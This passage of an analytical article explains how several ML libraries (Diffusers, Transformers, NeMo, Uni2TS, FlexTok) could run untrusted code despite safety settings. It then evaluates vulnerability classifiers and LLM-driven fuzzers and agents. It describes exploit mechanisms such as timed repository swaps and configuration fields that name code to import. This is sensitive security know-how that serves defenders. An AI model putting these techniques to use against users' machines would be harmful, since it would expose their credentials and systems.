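A user who leaves trust_remote_code off still depends on the library to enforce that setting. Before version 0.38.0, Diffusers failed to do so in several situations. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) traced all of these failures to how the library split the work between two functions. The first downloaded the model and stopped if it found custom code that the user had not approved. The second separately checked the downloaded files for custom code and ran it without checking whether the user had approved it.

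In CVE-2026-44827, the download and loading functions handled a missing value differently. If the user had not named a file of custom code, the option held None, Python's empty value. The download function correctly treated None as no file. The loading function inserted None into a file name and looked for "None.py". If the repository contained a file with that name, its code ran.

CVE-2026-45804 was a timing flaw. Diffusers requested the configuration first and the other files afterwards, taking the newest version each time. An attacker could change the repository between the requests, so that Diffusers checked a harmless configuration but loaded a different one. The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds and existed only when the user did not already have the files. It would be hard to target a particular person this way, but the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly switch between the two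 versions and catch some of the people downloading it.

GitHub user Vancir reported the remaining variants, which share the number CVE-2026-44513. If a user combined a model from one repository with custom code from another, Diffusers searched only the model's repository for code. If the model was already in a folder on the user's computer, the download function never ran, so the check didn't run either.

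Zaban and Shani describe all of these as "time-of-check to time-of-use" flaws, in which something changes after a program has checked it. Strictly, only CVE-2026-45804 fits that description. In the other cases, the check used the wrong rule, searched the wrong repository or did not happen. Fetching everything in a single request would have closed the timing gap but left the other flaws unfixed. The maintainers instead moved the check to the point where Diffusers loads the code, which every loading route goes through. In OSV's *Diffusers*, the advisory for CVE-2026-44513, they also attribute the flaw to the check's position.

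The two researchers reported their findings on 19 March 2026. They say version 0.38.0 was released on 30 April, while The Hacker News (2026) puts the release in early May. CVE-2026-45804 has a CVSS score of 7.5, and the others have scores of 8.8. Diffusers had about 7 million downloads a month, and 8.1 million in July 2026. These figures include automatic reinstallations, so they overstate the number of people affected.

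Zaban and Shani found a related problem in Transformers that affects people who have set trust_remote_code to True. The library records the exact version of a repository when it reads the configuration, but sometimes does not use that record when it fetches the code. The owner of a trusted repository could briefly replace the code between these two steps. Transformers prints a warning that it has downloaded a new version, then runs it.

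### Settings that name code

A configuration file can be dangerous when a library uses one of its values to choose what to import or build, even though the file contains only names and values.

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* describes how a model's configuration could make Transformers run an attacker's code even with trust_remote_code off. The library copied almost every field of the configuration into an internal object, including fields meant only for its own use. One such field selects the code for attention, the calculation that relates the words of a text to one another. The field could also name a Hugging Face repository of faster attention code, which Transformers would then download and import as a Python package, running code in it.

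The developers had anticipated part of the problem. Their code deleted the internal field when saving a configuration, and replaced the equivalent public field with the user's own choice when loading one. But it did not delete the internal field when loading, which is when the data come from an untrusted source.

The flaw, CVE-2026-4372, entered the library with version 4.56.0 on 29 August 2025. Version 5.3.0 fixed it on 4 March 2026, within ten days of the report. Transformers now ignores the dangerous fields and requires trust_remote_code for attention code from outside Hugging Face's official collection. The second change is stronger because it checks the download regardless of how the name was set, whereas a list of forbidden fields works only if the developers have thought of every dangerous one.

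The official record, OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's narrower range, from 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, is more credible because its researchers identified the change that introduced the flaw. The record gives a severity score of 7.8, although the finders had proposed 9.6. The record appeared on 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Until then, the only public notice was a line in the release notes that mentioned a "security vulnerability" without describing it.

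Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the fix, but the attack worked only if the user had also installed an optional package called kernels, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. The smaller number is a much better guide to the scale of the problem, though it also counts downloads rather than people. Pluto Security replies that machines with kernels installed tend to be more valuable, such as GPU servers that hold passwords for cloud services. This is plausible and would make each attack more harmful, but it doesn't make the larger number relevant.

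Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a similar mistake in three other libraries. All three used Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains. Hydra has a function that builds an object from the name of a class and the values to give it. The libraries used this function to build parts of a model from the model's own metadata. But the function accepts the name of anything Python can call, including Python's functions for running code.

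NVIDIA's NeMo, a framework for building AI models, had contained the mistake since at least 2020. In January 2026, more than 700 models on Hugging Face used its file format. The other two libraries work only with safetensors files. Salesforce's Uni2TS runs forecasting models with hundreds of thousands of downloads. It passed Hydra a value from the configuration file beside the model. FlexTok, an image-processing library by researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, had models with tens of thousands of downloads. It could also take the value from the metadata inside the safetensors file, so code could arrive in a format that people choose to avoid running code from model files.

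Unit 42 told the developers about the flaws in April 2025. FlexTok's researchers fixed theirs in June, Salesforce fixed Uni2TS on 31 July, and NVIDIA fixed NeMo in version 2.3.2. According to TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked*, all three were fixed before the end of July. The NeMo flaw, CVE-2025-23304, has a severity score of 7.8. Unit 42 rates the Uni2TS flaw, CVE-2026-22584, "high", while TechRadar rates it "critical", with a score of 9.8. As of December 2025, Unit 42 knew of no attacks that used any of the three flaws.

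All three repairs use allow lists, but a simple list of names is not enough. NeMo first checks that a name begins with a package it expects. Those packages import Python's system functions, so a name that begins correctly can still lead to one of them. NeMo therefore also looks up the item and checks which class or module it really belongs to. Hydra's developers wrote a list of forbidden functions, but Unit 42 easily got round it with indirect names, and as of January 2026 no Hydra release included the list. Other libraries may also be affected. Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face use, and almost 50 of them use Hydra in some way.

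### Whether a model is a program

TensorFlow's security policy treats models as programs, and using an untrusted model as equivalent to running untrusted code. PyTorch Hub's documentation also warns that "models are programs", as Siddiq and colleagues note. If that is right, someone who loads a stranger's model and has their passwords stolen has made the same mistake as someone who runs a stranger's program, and the library has no flaw to fix.

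The description is accurate for many formats. A pickle file is a list of instructions, and a TorchScript model could read and write files without any Python code. The position also leads to good practice, such as Pluto Security's advice to load models in an isolated process with no passwords or internet access. This limits the damage however the code gets in.

It is less convincing as a rule for deciding who is at fault. It would excuse PyTorch for CVE-2025-32434, and Transformers and Diffusers for the flaws that bypassed trust_remote_code. In each case the library had a setting to keep a model's code from running, but the code ran even though users had done what the maintainers recommended. TensorFlow's maintainers do not excuse everything a model does either. They fixed CVE-2021-37689, the empty-list flaw described earlier, even though it required a crafted model.

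A better test of whether the library is at fault is what its documentation and default settings led the user to expect. Someone who sets trust_remote_code to True for an unknown author's model has been careless, and the library is not at fault if the code is malicious. The makers of NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok had not promised that loading files was safe, but according to Unit 42 they had not warned users to load only trusted files either. A user had no reason to think that a forecasting model stored as safetensors could run commands, so these were flaws in the libraries.

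Hydra is not responsible for the mistake, because its function is meant to call whatever the configuration names. The same CVE rule applies here as to the sparse-tensor flaw, which was assigned to vLLM and not to PyTorch. But the mistake was easier to make because Hydra's documentation did not warn that the function could run an attacker's code until after Unit 42 had found the problem.

Cases of partial consent are harder to judge. A Diffusers user who names a second repository as the source of custom code has, in a sense, asked for that code to run. But the library was supposed to refuse until the user also set trust_remote_code, and a user might have counted on that refusal for a chance to read the code first. In the Transformers case, the user has approved the code, perhaps after reading it, and then receives a different version with a warning. The library is also at fault there, because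 it had recorded which version the user was loading but did not use that record. Until every loading route uses the recorded version, users can protect themselves by specifying the exact version they have read.

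## Classifiers that label code as vulnerable

The configuration flaw in Transformers, one of the most widely used model libraries, was present for about six months before anyone reported it. A scanner or classifier can automatically check every function in such a library and flag those that deserve a closer look. Its usefulness depends on how many real vulnerabilities it flags and how many harmless functions a reviewer has to read to find them.

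### Rules that match suspicious code

A rule-based scanner raises an alert wherever code matches one of its hand-written patterns. The simplest rules match names. Flawfinder, for example, searches the text of a C or C++ program for functions that programmers often misuse, such as those that copy data without checking whether it fits. Bandit and Semgrep parse the code first, so a rule can look for a call to pickle's loading function and ignore the same word in a comment.

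These rules raise false alerts because whether a line is dangerous often depends on code elsewhere. Copying n bytes is safe if an earlier line has checked that n bytes will fit, but Flawfinder flags the copy either way. Some scanners, such as Meta's Infer, follow values from one function to another and can take the earlier check into account, but they still depend on rules that describe what a mistake looks like.

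Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Static Bug Detection for Machine Learning Libraries*, tested five scanners on 410 known security-related bugs in TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and Mlpack. For each bug, they ran the scanners on the code as it was just before the fix, looked for alerts connected to the lines that the fix changed, and read those alerts to rule out coincidences. Flawfinder found five of the bugs and RATS, a similar tool, found two, one of which Flawfinder had also found. Cppcheck, Infer and the Clang static analyzer found none. That makes six bugs out of 410, or 1.5%. (The paper's abstract gives 0.01%, which is a slip.)

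Even six may be too many, because in one case, a TensorFlow bug, Flawfinder flagged the right line for an unrelated reason. Developers fixed the bug by giving a thread four times as much memory for its stack. Flawfinder flagged the line because it contains the name "StrCat", which is also the name of a Windows function that can write past the end of a block of memory. TensorFlow's StrCat is a different function that returns a new piece of text.

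An earlier study of 27 general software projects found that scanners detected between 20% and 53% of known bugs. The two studies used different tools and different ways of matching alerts to bugs, so their results are only roughly comparable, but Shiri Harzevili and colleagues give good reasons for the gap. Many bugs in these libraries consist of a missing check. One TensorFlow function read the third dimension of a tensor without checking that the tensor had three, and that code contains no suspicious name for a rule to match. In another case, TensorFlow failed to release memory after reading a damaged PNG image, because an error check ended the function before the line that releases it. To catch this bug, a scanner must identify which of TensorFlow's own functions releases the memory and detect that the error check can skip it. Cppcheck had no rule for that function.

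Someone could write such rules, so the result applies to the tools and rules of 2023 and doesn't show that the approach must fail. The test also didn't include Bandit, Semgrep or CodeQL.

### From source code to a score

A learned detector gets its patterns from examples of vulnerable and safe code. LineVul, a well-known detector, scores C and C++ functions. *AIBugHunter* (Fu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2023) describes how LineVul works.

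LineVul first splits a function into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A rare name such as "buffer_size" might become "buffer", "_" and "size", so the model can process names that were not in its training data. Each token then gets an embedding. A transformer, a type of neural network, revises these embeddings in several rounds, each time mixing in information from the other tokens. Attention weights determine how much each token contributes. After a few rounds, the embedding of a variable used as an array index can reflect a check on that variable twenty lines earlier.

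The last step turns an embedding h that represents the whole function into a score between 0 and 1. In a simple version, it is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h multiplies each number in h by a learned weight and adds up the results, and b is another learned number. During training, the program compares the score with the function's label (1 for vulnerable, 0 for safe) and adjusts the weights throughout the network to reduce the difference. To suggest where a flaw is, LineVul adds up the attention that each line received and ranks the lines. A high rank means that a line had a large influence on the calculation, which doesn't necessarily make it the faulty one.

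Fu and colleagues built LineVul into AIBugHunter, a VS Code extension that scans the C or C++ file the developer has open. For each function that LineVul flags, other models name the probable CWE type, estimate the severity and suggest a fix. In tests on vulnerable functions, the CWE model named the right type 65% of the time. Fu and colleagues also surveyed 21 software practitioners, 90% of whom said they would consider using the tool. The survey suggests that developers want this kind of help, but it is weak evidence that the alerts are right.

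Graph models take a program graph as input instead of a list of tokens. The nodes can be statements or variables. Some edges connect each statement to those that can run after it, and others connect the place where the program sets a value to the places that use it. A graph neural network combines the nodes' embeddings into one embedding for the whole function and scores it. Devign, from 2019, is one such detector.

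General language models such as GPT-4 can judge code without special training. The user gives the model a function, asks whether it is vulnerable, and may ask it to reason step by step first. LineVul's network is also a language model, but it is small and can only produce scores.

| Detector | Usual input | What the input makes available | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence model, such as LineVul | Tokens of one function | Names, and the order of the code | Explicit links between a check and the value it protects; the function's callers |
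| Graph model, such as Devign | Graph of one function | The order in which statements can run, and where values go | The function's callers, unless the graph includes them |
| General language model, such as GPT-4 | One function, plus any other text that fits | Names, comments and any documentation or callers that the user adds | Whatever the user leaves out |

A general language model can also use what it learned in training about well-known libraries and types of weakness. But if the check that makes a function safe is in its caller, and the input contains only the function, none of the three has the information to decide whether the function is vulnerable.

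### When vulnerable functions are rare

Suppose that 100 of a library's 10,000 functions are vulnerable. A detector flags 80% of the vulnerable functions and 5% of the safe ones (its false-positive rate). The result is

true alerts = 0.80 × 100 = 80

false alerts = 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

precision = 80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14%

A reviewer would reject about six alerts for every correct one. On a test set of 5,000 vulnerable and 5,000 safe functions, the same detector would produce 4,000 true alerts and 250 false ones, a precision of 94%. For half of its alerts in the library to be correct, it could flag only about 0.8% of the safe functions there.

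Many papers report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector in this example has an F1 score of 86% on the balanced test and 24% on the library, although it distinguishes vulnerable functions from safe ones equally well in both. A published F1 score therefore means little unless the paper also gives the share of vulnerable functions in the test.

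### Wrong labels and leaked test data

Training a detector takes thousands of labelled functions, and most large datasets get their labels from vulnerability fixes. Dataset makers collect commits (recorded changes to a project's code) that repaired a known vulnerability. They label the old version of every changed function as vulnerable, and the new versions and unchanged functions as safe. But a commit often does more than one thing. If a programmer adds a missing check to one function and adjusts three others to match, the dataset gains one correct "vulnerable" label and three wrong ones.

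*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares the accuracy of the "vulnerable" labels in several datasets. It also counts how many vulnerable functions in the test data appear in the training data with no differences except spacing.

| Dataset | Correct "vulnerable" labels | Test functions copied from training data |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 24% | 0.6% |
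| Big-Vul | 25% | 12.7% |
| CVEfixes | 52% | 18.9% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 3.3% |
| PrimeVul | 86–92% | 0% |

The label figures for Big-Vul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul come from an earlier audit. Ding and colleagues checked the other two datasets using samples of 50 functions. Figures from samples that small could be off by ten points, but the differences between the datasets are much larger.

LineVul was trained on Big-Vul, where about three in four functions labelled vulnerable were not vulnerable. A model can do well on such data by learning which functions programmers tend to change when they fix something. These faulty labels also weaken the claim by Fu and colleagues that LineVul is more accurate than Cppcheck, because a comparison that uses them favours the tool trained on them.

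Devign's labels contain many errors, despite careful human labelling. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, a review by Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), reports that four security researchers spent 600 hours on the work. However, the researchers judged whole commits and then labelled every function in a chosen commit as vulnerable, and Ding and colleagues found that many of the commits had not fixed a vulnerability at all. The review still counts Devign's labels as "verified", which means only that someone checked them. Its finding that 51 of 88 datasets have verified labels therefore overstates how many have reliable ones.

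Copied functions are one form of leakage, in which a model's training data reveal test answers. Splitting a dataset's functions at random also causes leakage, because the training data may then contain the repaired version of a function whose vulnerable version is in the test data, or a function that the same commit fixed in the same way as one in the test data. In one study that Nong and colleagues cite, detectors lost more than half of their performance on realistic code, partly because up to 68% of the original test and training data were duplicates.

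Dataset builders can avoid much of this leakage by putting older code in the training set and newer code in the test set, which takes little work compared with checking labels. Even so, of the 90 datasets for which Nong and colleagues considered leakage relevant, 49 came with no mention of it, and another five used a random split without removing duplicates. The reviewers chose influential and unusual datasets rather than a random sample, so these shares may not hold for the whole field.

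### Scores under a stricter test

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to avoid these problems. They labelled a function as vulnerable only if it was the only function the commit changed, or if the CVE's description named it or its file. After removing duplicates, they had 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones from 755 projects. They used the newest tenth of the commits as test data, where 2.7% of the functions are vulnerable.

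The most frequently quoted result is for StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters. After training on Big-Vul, it had an F1 score of 68% on Big-Vul's own test and 3% on PrimeVul's. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because PrimeVul's test was harder and also came from a dataset the model hadn't been trained on. When trained on PrimeVul, the model scored 18% on that test. Some of the remaining gap may be due to how rare vulnerable functions are in PrimeVul, since rarity by itself lowers F1.

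Ding and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't have this flaw. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 0.5% of the safe functions, then counted how many vulnerable ones it missed. The five open models they tested missed between 62% and 82% on Big-Vul, and between 89% and 92% on PrimeVul after training on it. So the models were already much weaker on Big-Vul than their F1 scores suggested, and moving to PrimeVul made less difference than the fall in F1 from 68% to 3% implies. In the library of 10,000 functions, a detector that misses 90% at this setting would give a reviewer about 10 true alerts and 50 false ones.

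Changes to the training barely helped. The researchers weighted errors on vulnerable functions up to 40 times as heavily as other errors, and trained a model to give safe and vulnerable functions less similar embeddings. F1 rose by a few points at best, and the share of missed vulnerabilities stayed near 90%.

Ding and colleagues also tested the models on pairs of functions, one vulnerable and the other its repaired version. A pair counts as correct only if the model flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one. This is difficult because a repair may change a single line, and a model that has learned only what risky code tends to look like will label both versions the same. StarCoder2 got 2.3% of the 564 pairs right and labeled both versions safe in 88%. GPT-4 got 12.9% right when prompted to reason step by step.

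GPT-4 had some ability to tell a flaw from its fix, though far too little for a reviewer to rely on. It gave the flawed and fixed versions of a function different answers in about 120 pairs, labelling both versions correctly in 73 and both incorrectly in 47. The paper describes GPT-4 as no better than guessing, since tossing a coin for each function would get about 25% of the pairs right. That description is slightly too harsh, because a coin often gives the two versions different answers by chance, whereas GPT-4 usually gave both the same answer and so got no credit.

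### Functions without their callers

A detector that looks at one function at a time may not have enough information to tell whether the function is vulnerable. For example, a function that writes to position p of an array is safe if every caller checks p first, but vulnerable if one caller takes p directly from a network request. Ding and colleagues suspect that human experts would also fail without this context, and recommend giving detectors more of the surrounding code.

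Existing data make that hard. Of the 41 datasets of code samples in the review by Nong and colleagues, 20 draw on real projects or CVEs, but only three keep each sample in its deployed form. The rest mostly contain functions or files cut out of larger projects. The reviewers also report on Mono, which re-examined one dataset built from fixes. It corrected 31% of the labels and found that for one in six CVEs, the code supplied was not enough to work out the cause.

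Correcting wrong labels can improve a detector's training, but relabelling doesn't help when an example has too little code to determine whether it is vulnerable. Such an example is useful only if more code is added. A model that classifies it correctly without that code has probably picked up on something else, such as a project's naming style.

### MetaVul and newer models

The paired test remains hard for newer models than those Ding and colleagues tested. In April 2026 the security company ZeroPath reported that Claude Opus 4.6 often failed to distinguish vulnerable functions from their fixes in PrimeVul. Anthropic had shown in February that the same model could find previously unknown vulnerabilities. The two results are compatible because an agent searching a whole project can look up a function's callers and run the code to confirm a suspected flaw, neither of which is possible when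 judging an isolated function.

In *MetaVul*, Ceka, Garg and colleagues (2026) tried to improve such judgements by changing the harness, the program that gives a model instructions and interprets its answers, while leaving the model unchanged. One copy of the model wrote a new harness after studying the earlier ones and their scores and mistakes. Another copy used the new harness to judge 202 pairs of functions, and the cycle repeated up to 15 times. The researchers then tested the best harnesses on 430 PrimeVul pairs not used in this process.

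The share of correct pairs rose for all four models on both datasets. The figures are gains over the original harness, in percentage points.

| Model | Gain on the 202 tuning pairs | Gain on the 430 PrimeVul pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 21.3 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21.8 | 25.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.3 | 8.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.4 | 5.6 |

Three of the four gains were much smaller on PrimeVul, which suggests that some of the improvement was specific to the tuning pairs. When a run produced several good harnesses, Ceka and colleagues reported the one that did best, which makes the PrimeVul gains look somewhat larger. But harnesses also helped models that had not been used to develop them. The harness developed with Opus 4.6 raised the newer Opus 5's score by 14.7 points, to 1.7 times the original.

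DeepSeek's score rose by 25.8 points to 2.9 times its starting value, which implies that it went from about 14% to 39% of pairs correct. By the same calculation, Opus 5 went from roughly 21% to 36%. Both final scores are above the 25% expected from coin flips, but both models still got more than 60% of the pairs wrong.

Ceka and colleagues give full figures for GPT-4o, which got 103 of 435 pairs right with the best new harness. It got 74 right with the original harness and 81 with the best earlier method, a mock trial in which several agents debate the verdict. Most of the improvement came from flagging fewer functions. GPT-4o flagged 33% of repaired functions, down from 54%, but its recall also fell, from 58% to 43%. If it flagged 33% of the safe functions in the library of 10,000, it would produce 43 true alerts and nearly 3,300 false ones. The number of false alerts would probably be lower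 in practice, because most safe functions differ from a vulnerable one by more than a recent repair, but the paired test can't show how much lower because it contains no ordinary functions.

Some models may have seen these fixes during training. Ceka and colleagues respond that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, before PrimeVul was released, and that the original harness would have scored higher if the models had memorised the answers. The first argument is weak because the CVEs date from 2008 to 2022, so many of the fixes were public well before PrimeVul collected them. The second is more convincing, though the models could still have memorised a few cases.

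### Evidence from machine-learning libraries

The 1.5% detection rate was measured on machine-learning libraries, but it is for rule-based scanners and mostly compiled code. LineVul, StarCoder2, GPT-4 and MetaVul were scored on C and C++ functions from a wide range of projects, with no separate results for frameworks or model servers. Any estimate of how well they would do on PyTorch or vLLM is therefore an inference.

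Classifiers will probably do no better on machine-learning software. *Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models* (2024) reports that earlier work found detectors have trouble with projects absent from their training data. General C and C++ projects may contain few mistakes in tensor shapes, so a detector trained on them may have had few such examples to learn from. Of the 93 datasets that Nong and colleagues examined, 58 name a programming language. C or C++ appears in 27 and Python in 20, so there are examples for both parts of a framework. But 45 of the 58 cover only one language, so examples of Python code passing a bad value to C++ are rare.

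Several of the flaws described earlier also span more than one function. In Diffusers, one function checked whether the user had approved custom code, and another loaded the code. A detector given only the loading function would have had no evidence that the check was incomplete. The same applies to the vLLM flaw of November 2025, where a call to torch.load was dangerous because the tensor came from a client.

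A function-level detector is better suited to other flaws. In TensorFlow's empty-list flaw, CVE-2021-37689, the mistake and its three-line fix were in the same function. A size calculation that overflows 32 bits can also be visible within a few lines. Integer overflow was the most common type among the 410 bugs, with 86 cases, but Shiri Harzevili and colleagues record only one alert of that type, from Flawfinder. A learned detector might find more integer overflows, but testing that would require data from these libraries with checked labels, a realistic share of safe functions and a split by date.

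## Generated tests and language-model agents

A classifier judges code without running it, so a person still has to check each alert, whereas a fuzzer runs the code and reports each finding with an input that a maintainer can try. Machine-learning libraries are hard to fuzz because they reject most generated inputs before processing them.

### Why random calls fail

PyTorch's Fold operation, for example, combines overlapping patches into one image. Suppose that the image measures 8 by 8 pixels and each patch 3 by 3. A patch fits in 6 × 6 = 36 positions, so one dimension of the input must be exactly 36. Another must be a multiple of 9, the number of pixels in a patch. If a fuzzer picks both numbers at random between 1 and 100, the chance that both are acceptable is

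1/100 × 11/100 = 0.11%

or about one call in 900. The other calls end with an error message and never reach the code that does the arithmetic, which is where an out-of-bounds write would happen. A useful test input is therefore correct in nearly every respect and unusual in one.

Python adds to the difficulty because programmers don't have to declare which types a function accepts. Older fuzzers worked around this but left much of each library untested. FreeFuzz collected valid arguments from public code and altered them slightly, which let it test 468 of PyTorch's 1,593 public functions. Muffin built whole models, but only from functions whose restrictions someone had written by hand, and it reached 79 of TensorFlow's 3,316 functions.

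### Programs written by a language model

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Fuzzers* (Deng, Xia and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write the test programs. GitHub, a major source of training data for such models, held more than 400,000 projects that used PyTorch or TensorFlow, so a model had probably seen many correct calls to these libraries.

Their fuzzer, TitanFuzz, gave OpenAI's Codex model the name and arguments of a function, with instructions to import the library, create some input data and call the function. It collected 25 programs per function in this way. A smaller model called InCoder, which fills gaps in code, then produced variations. TitanFuzz blanked out part of a program, such as the arguments, the lines before or after the call, or the function's name, and InCoder wrote something new in the gap. TitanFuzz kept the variations that ran without an error and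 used a score to choose which programs to vary next:

score = D + U − R

D is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each operation uses the previous one's result, U is the number of different library functions in the program, and R is the number of repeated calls with the same inputs. The score favours programs that combine several functions, because some bugs appear only when functions are used together. In one PyTorch bug, a GPU lost the invalid values in a calculation only when the program passed one function's result directly to another.

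TitanFuzz called 1,329 PyTorch functions and 2,215 TensorFlow functions. Its programs ran 21% of PyTorch's Python lines and 40% of TensorFlow's, compared with 14% and 31% for DeepREL, the best earlier fuzzer in the comparison. The measuring tool counts only Python, so these percentages don't show how much of the compiled code the tests reached, and most memory errors happen there.

Coverage was also a poor guide to which part of TitanFuzz found the bugs. Codex's programs covered 20% of PyTorch's Python lines, and InCoder's variations on them added only one percentage point while nearly doubling the running time. But Codex's programs alone found 10 of the 53 bugs that developers later confirmed.

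### How a fault shows itself

A crash is the easiest sign of a fault to recognise, but many memory errors don't cause one. A sanitizer catches more of them. This compiler option adds checks to memory accesses and stops the program with a report if an access falls outside a valid block. The checks slow the program down, which matters less in testing than in normal use.

Neither method detects a wrong answer. A fuzzer rarely has a correct answer to check against, but frameworks usually have separate code for the CPU (the computer's main processor) and the GPU. TitanFuzz ran each program on both and compared the variables, ignoring small differences due to rounding. It found that PyTorch's histogram function counted invalid values in the lowest bar, but only on the CPU. It also found that TensorFlow's ParallelDynamicStitch function silently read outside its block of memory on the CPU, a bug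 the TensorFlow developers labelled a security vulnerability.

Some differences between the two processors are not bugs. TitanFuzz also reported that shifting a number's bits by a negative amount gave different results on the two, but the developers rejected the report because the result depends on each processor's instruction.

TitanFuzz detected 65 bugs. Developers confirmed 53, of which 41 were new to them, and rejected eight. Of the confirmed bugs, 34 were wrong results and 19 were crashes. A wrong result such as an incorrect histogram bar seldom helps an attacker, so these totals are a poor measure of how many vulnerabilities TitanFuzz found.

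### Learning from old bugs

A model trained on ordinary code tends to write ordinary programs, the kind that a library's users have in effect already tested. *Large Language Models are Edge-Case Fuzzers* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents FuzzGPT, which uses programs from old bug reports to make the tests more unusual. The researchers collected 1,750 such programs for PyTorch and 633 for TensorFlow.

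In the default version, Codex receives six examples of old bugs, each with the function's name, a short description and the program that triggered the bug. It then gets the name of a new function, describes a bug that the function might have, and writes a program to trigger it. Another version cuts off the end of an old program and has the model complete it with a call to the new function. The researchers also trained another model, CodeGen, on the whole collection.

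One of the old bugs involved a tensor with a dimension of size zero. From this example, Codex produced an empty tensor for PixelShuffle, a function common in image processing, and PyTorch crashed when it computed the gradient (the quantity that guides training). TensorFlow's CVE-2021-37689 came from the same kind of oversight, since nobody had considered an empty list. In another case, Codex suggested a "buffer sharing issue" when copying an array into TensorFlow. Its program copied an array and changed the original, and the copy on the CPU changed too. Google's security team confirmed this as a vulnerability because someone could use it to alter data that a program treats as a safe copy.

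Old bugs helped more than requests for unusual programs. In a trial on 50 PyTorch functions, Codex covered 25,893 lines when it completed old programs, compared with 22,917 when it had only a written description. When the researchers told ChatGPT to use functions "in a very strange way", without showing it any old bugs, the share of programs that ran fell from 55% to 36% and coverage hardly changed.

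On the full libraries, the best versions of FuzzGPT covered 34% of PyTorch's Python lines and 54% of TensorFlow's. FuzzGPT detected 76 bugs, and developers confirmed 61, including 49 new ones. TitanFuzz found only 11 of those 49, even with the same methods for recognising faults. Deng and colleagues count 11 of the new bugs as "high-priority bugs or security vulnerabilities", so at most about one in five were vulnerabilities. The share was probably lower, because developers can give a bug high priority for reasons unrelated to security.

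### Library fuzzers of 2025 and 2026

Later researchers thought language models could write more unusual tests with fewer resources. *Your Fix Is My Exploit* (2025) argued that fuzzers based on language models still lacked detailed information about edge cases in a function's inputs.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (Qin, 2025) presents FlashFuzz, which uses the language model to write a harness for each function. A harness is a small program that turns raw bytes from a fuzzer into tensors and other arguments. A conventional fuzzer can then run it on many inputs without calling the model again, and keep the inputs that reach new code. Feedback about which code runs was of little use to Xiao and colleagues in 2017, when they tested whole classifiers, but a harness for one function can vary the shapes and options that determine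 which part of the function runs.

FlashFuzz produced working harnesses for 1,151 PyTorch functions and 662 TensorFlow functions. Its coverage was at best two to three times that of earlier fuzzers, including TitanFuzz, but it tested far fewer TensorFlow functions than TitanFuzz had. It therefore appears to have gained depth but lost some breadth. Qin reports 42 previously unknown bugs, eight of which developers had already fixed.

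*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes TransFuzz, a tool for finding silent bugs, which cause wrong behaviour without a crash. TransFuzz transfers the pattern of a known bug to other functions and uses a check designed for that type of bug. A language model then reviews the reason for the transfer and what the test did to filter out false alarms. TransFuzz found 31 silent bugs and 25 crashes in PyTorch. Using patterns learned from PyTorch, it found another 23 crashes in two other frameworks, TensorFlow and MindSpore.

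Comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 96% of the silent bugs. If both versions of a function contain the same mistake, they return the same wrong answer. The figure probably overstates how weak the method is in general, because 74% of these bugs were more than three years old and other researchers had been comparing results across processors for much of that time. The bugs that were easy to find that way may already have been fixed.

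| Fuzzer | Libraries | Bugs detected | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| TitanFuzz (2022) | PyTorch, TensorFlow | 65 | 41 confirmed as new, at least one of them a vulnerability |
| FuzzGPT (2023) | PyTorch, TensorFlow | 76 | 49 confirmed as new, 11 of them high-priority bugs or vulnerabilities |
| FlashFuzz (2025) | PyTorch, TensorFlow | 42 | 8 fixed |
| TransFuzz (2026) | PyTorch, TensorFlow, MindSpore | 79 | 12 have CVE numbers |

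TransFuzz's 12 CVEs, 15% of the bugs it found, are the clearest security result of the four. That share depends partly on how readily each project publishes advisories, and TensorFlow has published far more than PyTorch. The danger a crash poses to a user also depends on whether their application lets untrusted people choose tensor shapes.

### How an agent tests a suspicion

Fuzzing would not have found the FaceHugger flaws in Diffusers, because nothing crashed and no result was wrong when the library ran custom code that the user had not approved. A tester has to know how the library is supposed to behave to recognise the problem. An agent can read the documentation, compare it with the code and write a test for any difference.

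The work may take many steps, and the model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Many agents therefore keep notes on what they have examined and which ideas failed, as Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a review of 100 papers.

Suppose an agent notices that an image-reading program multiplies width by height in 32 bits. Its hypothesis is that a very large image might get too little memory, but the calling function may already limit the size. The agent checks every caller for a limit. If it finds none, it creates an image file with very large declared dimensions, builds the program with a sanitizer and runs it on the file. A sanitizer report of a write outside the allocated memory supports the hypothesis. If the program rejects the image, the agent looks for the check it overlooked, then revises the test or drops the idea.

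A careful agent reports only failures it can reproduce from a clean start, and attaches the input that triggers each one. This removes many of the false alarms a classifier would produce, but the test has to resemble a real attack. If the agent calls an internal function directly with a value no outsider could send, a crash shows a weakness in the code but not a vulnerability.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

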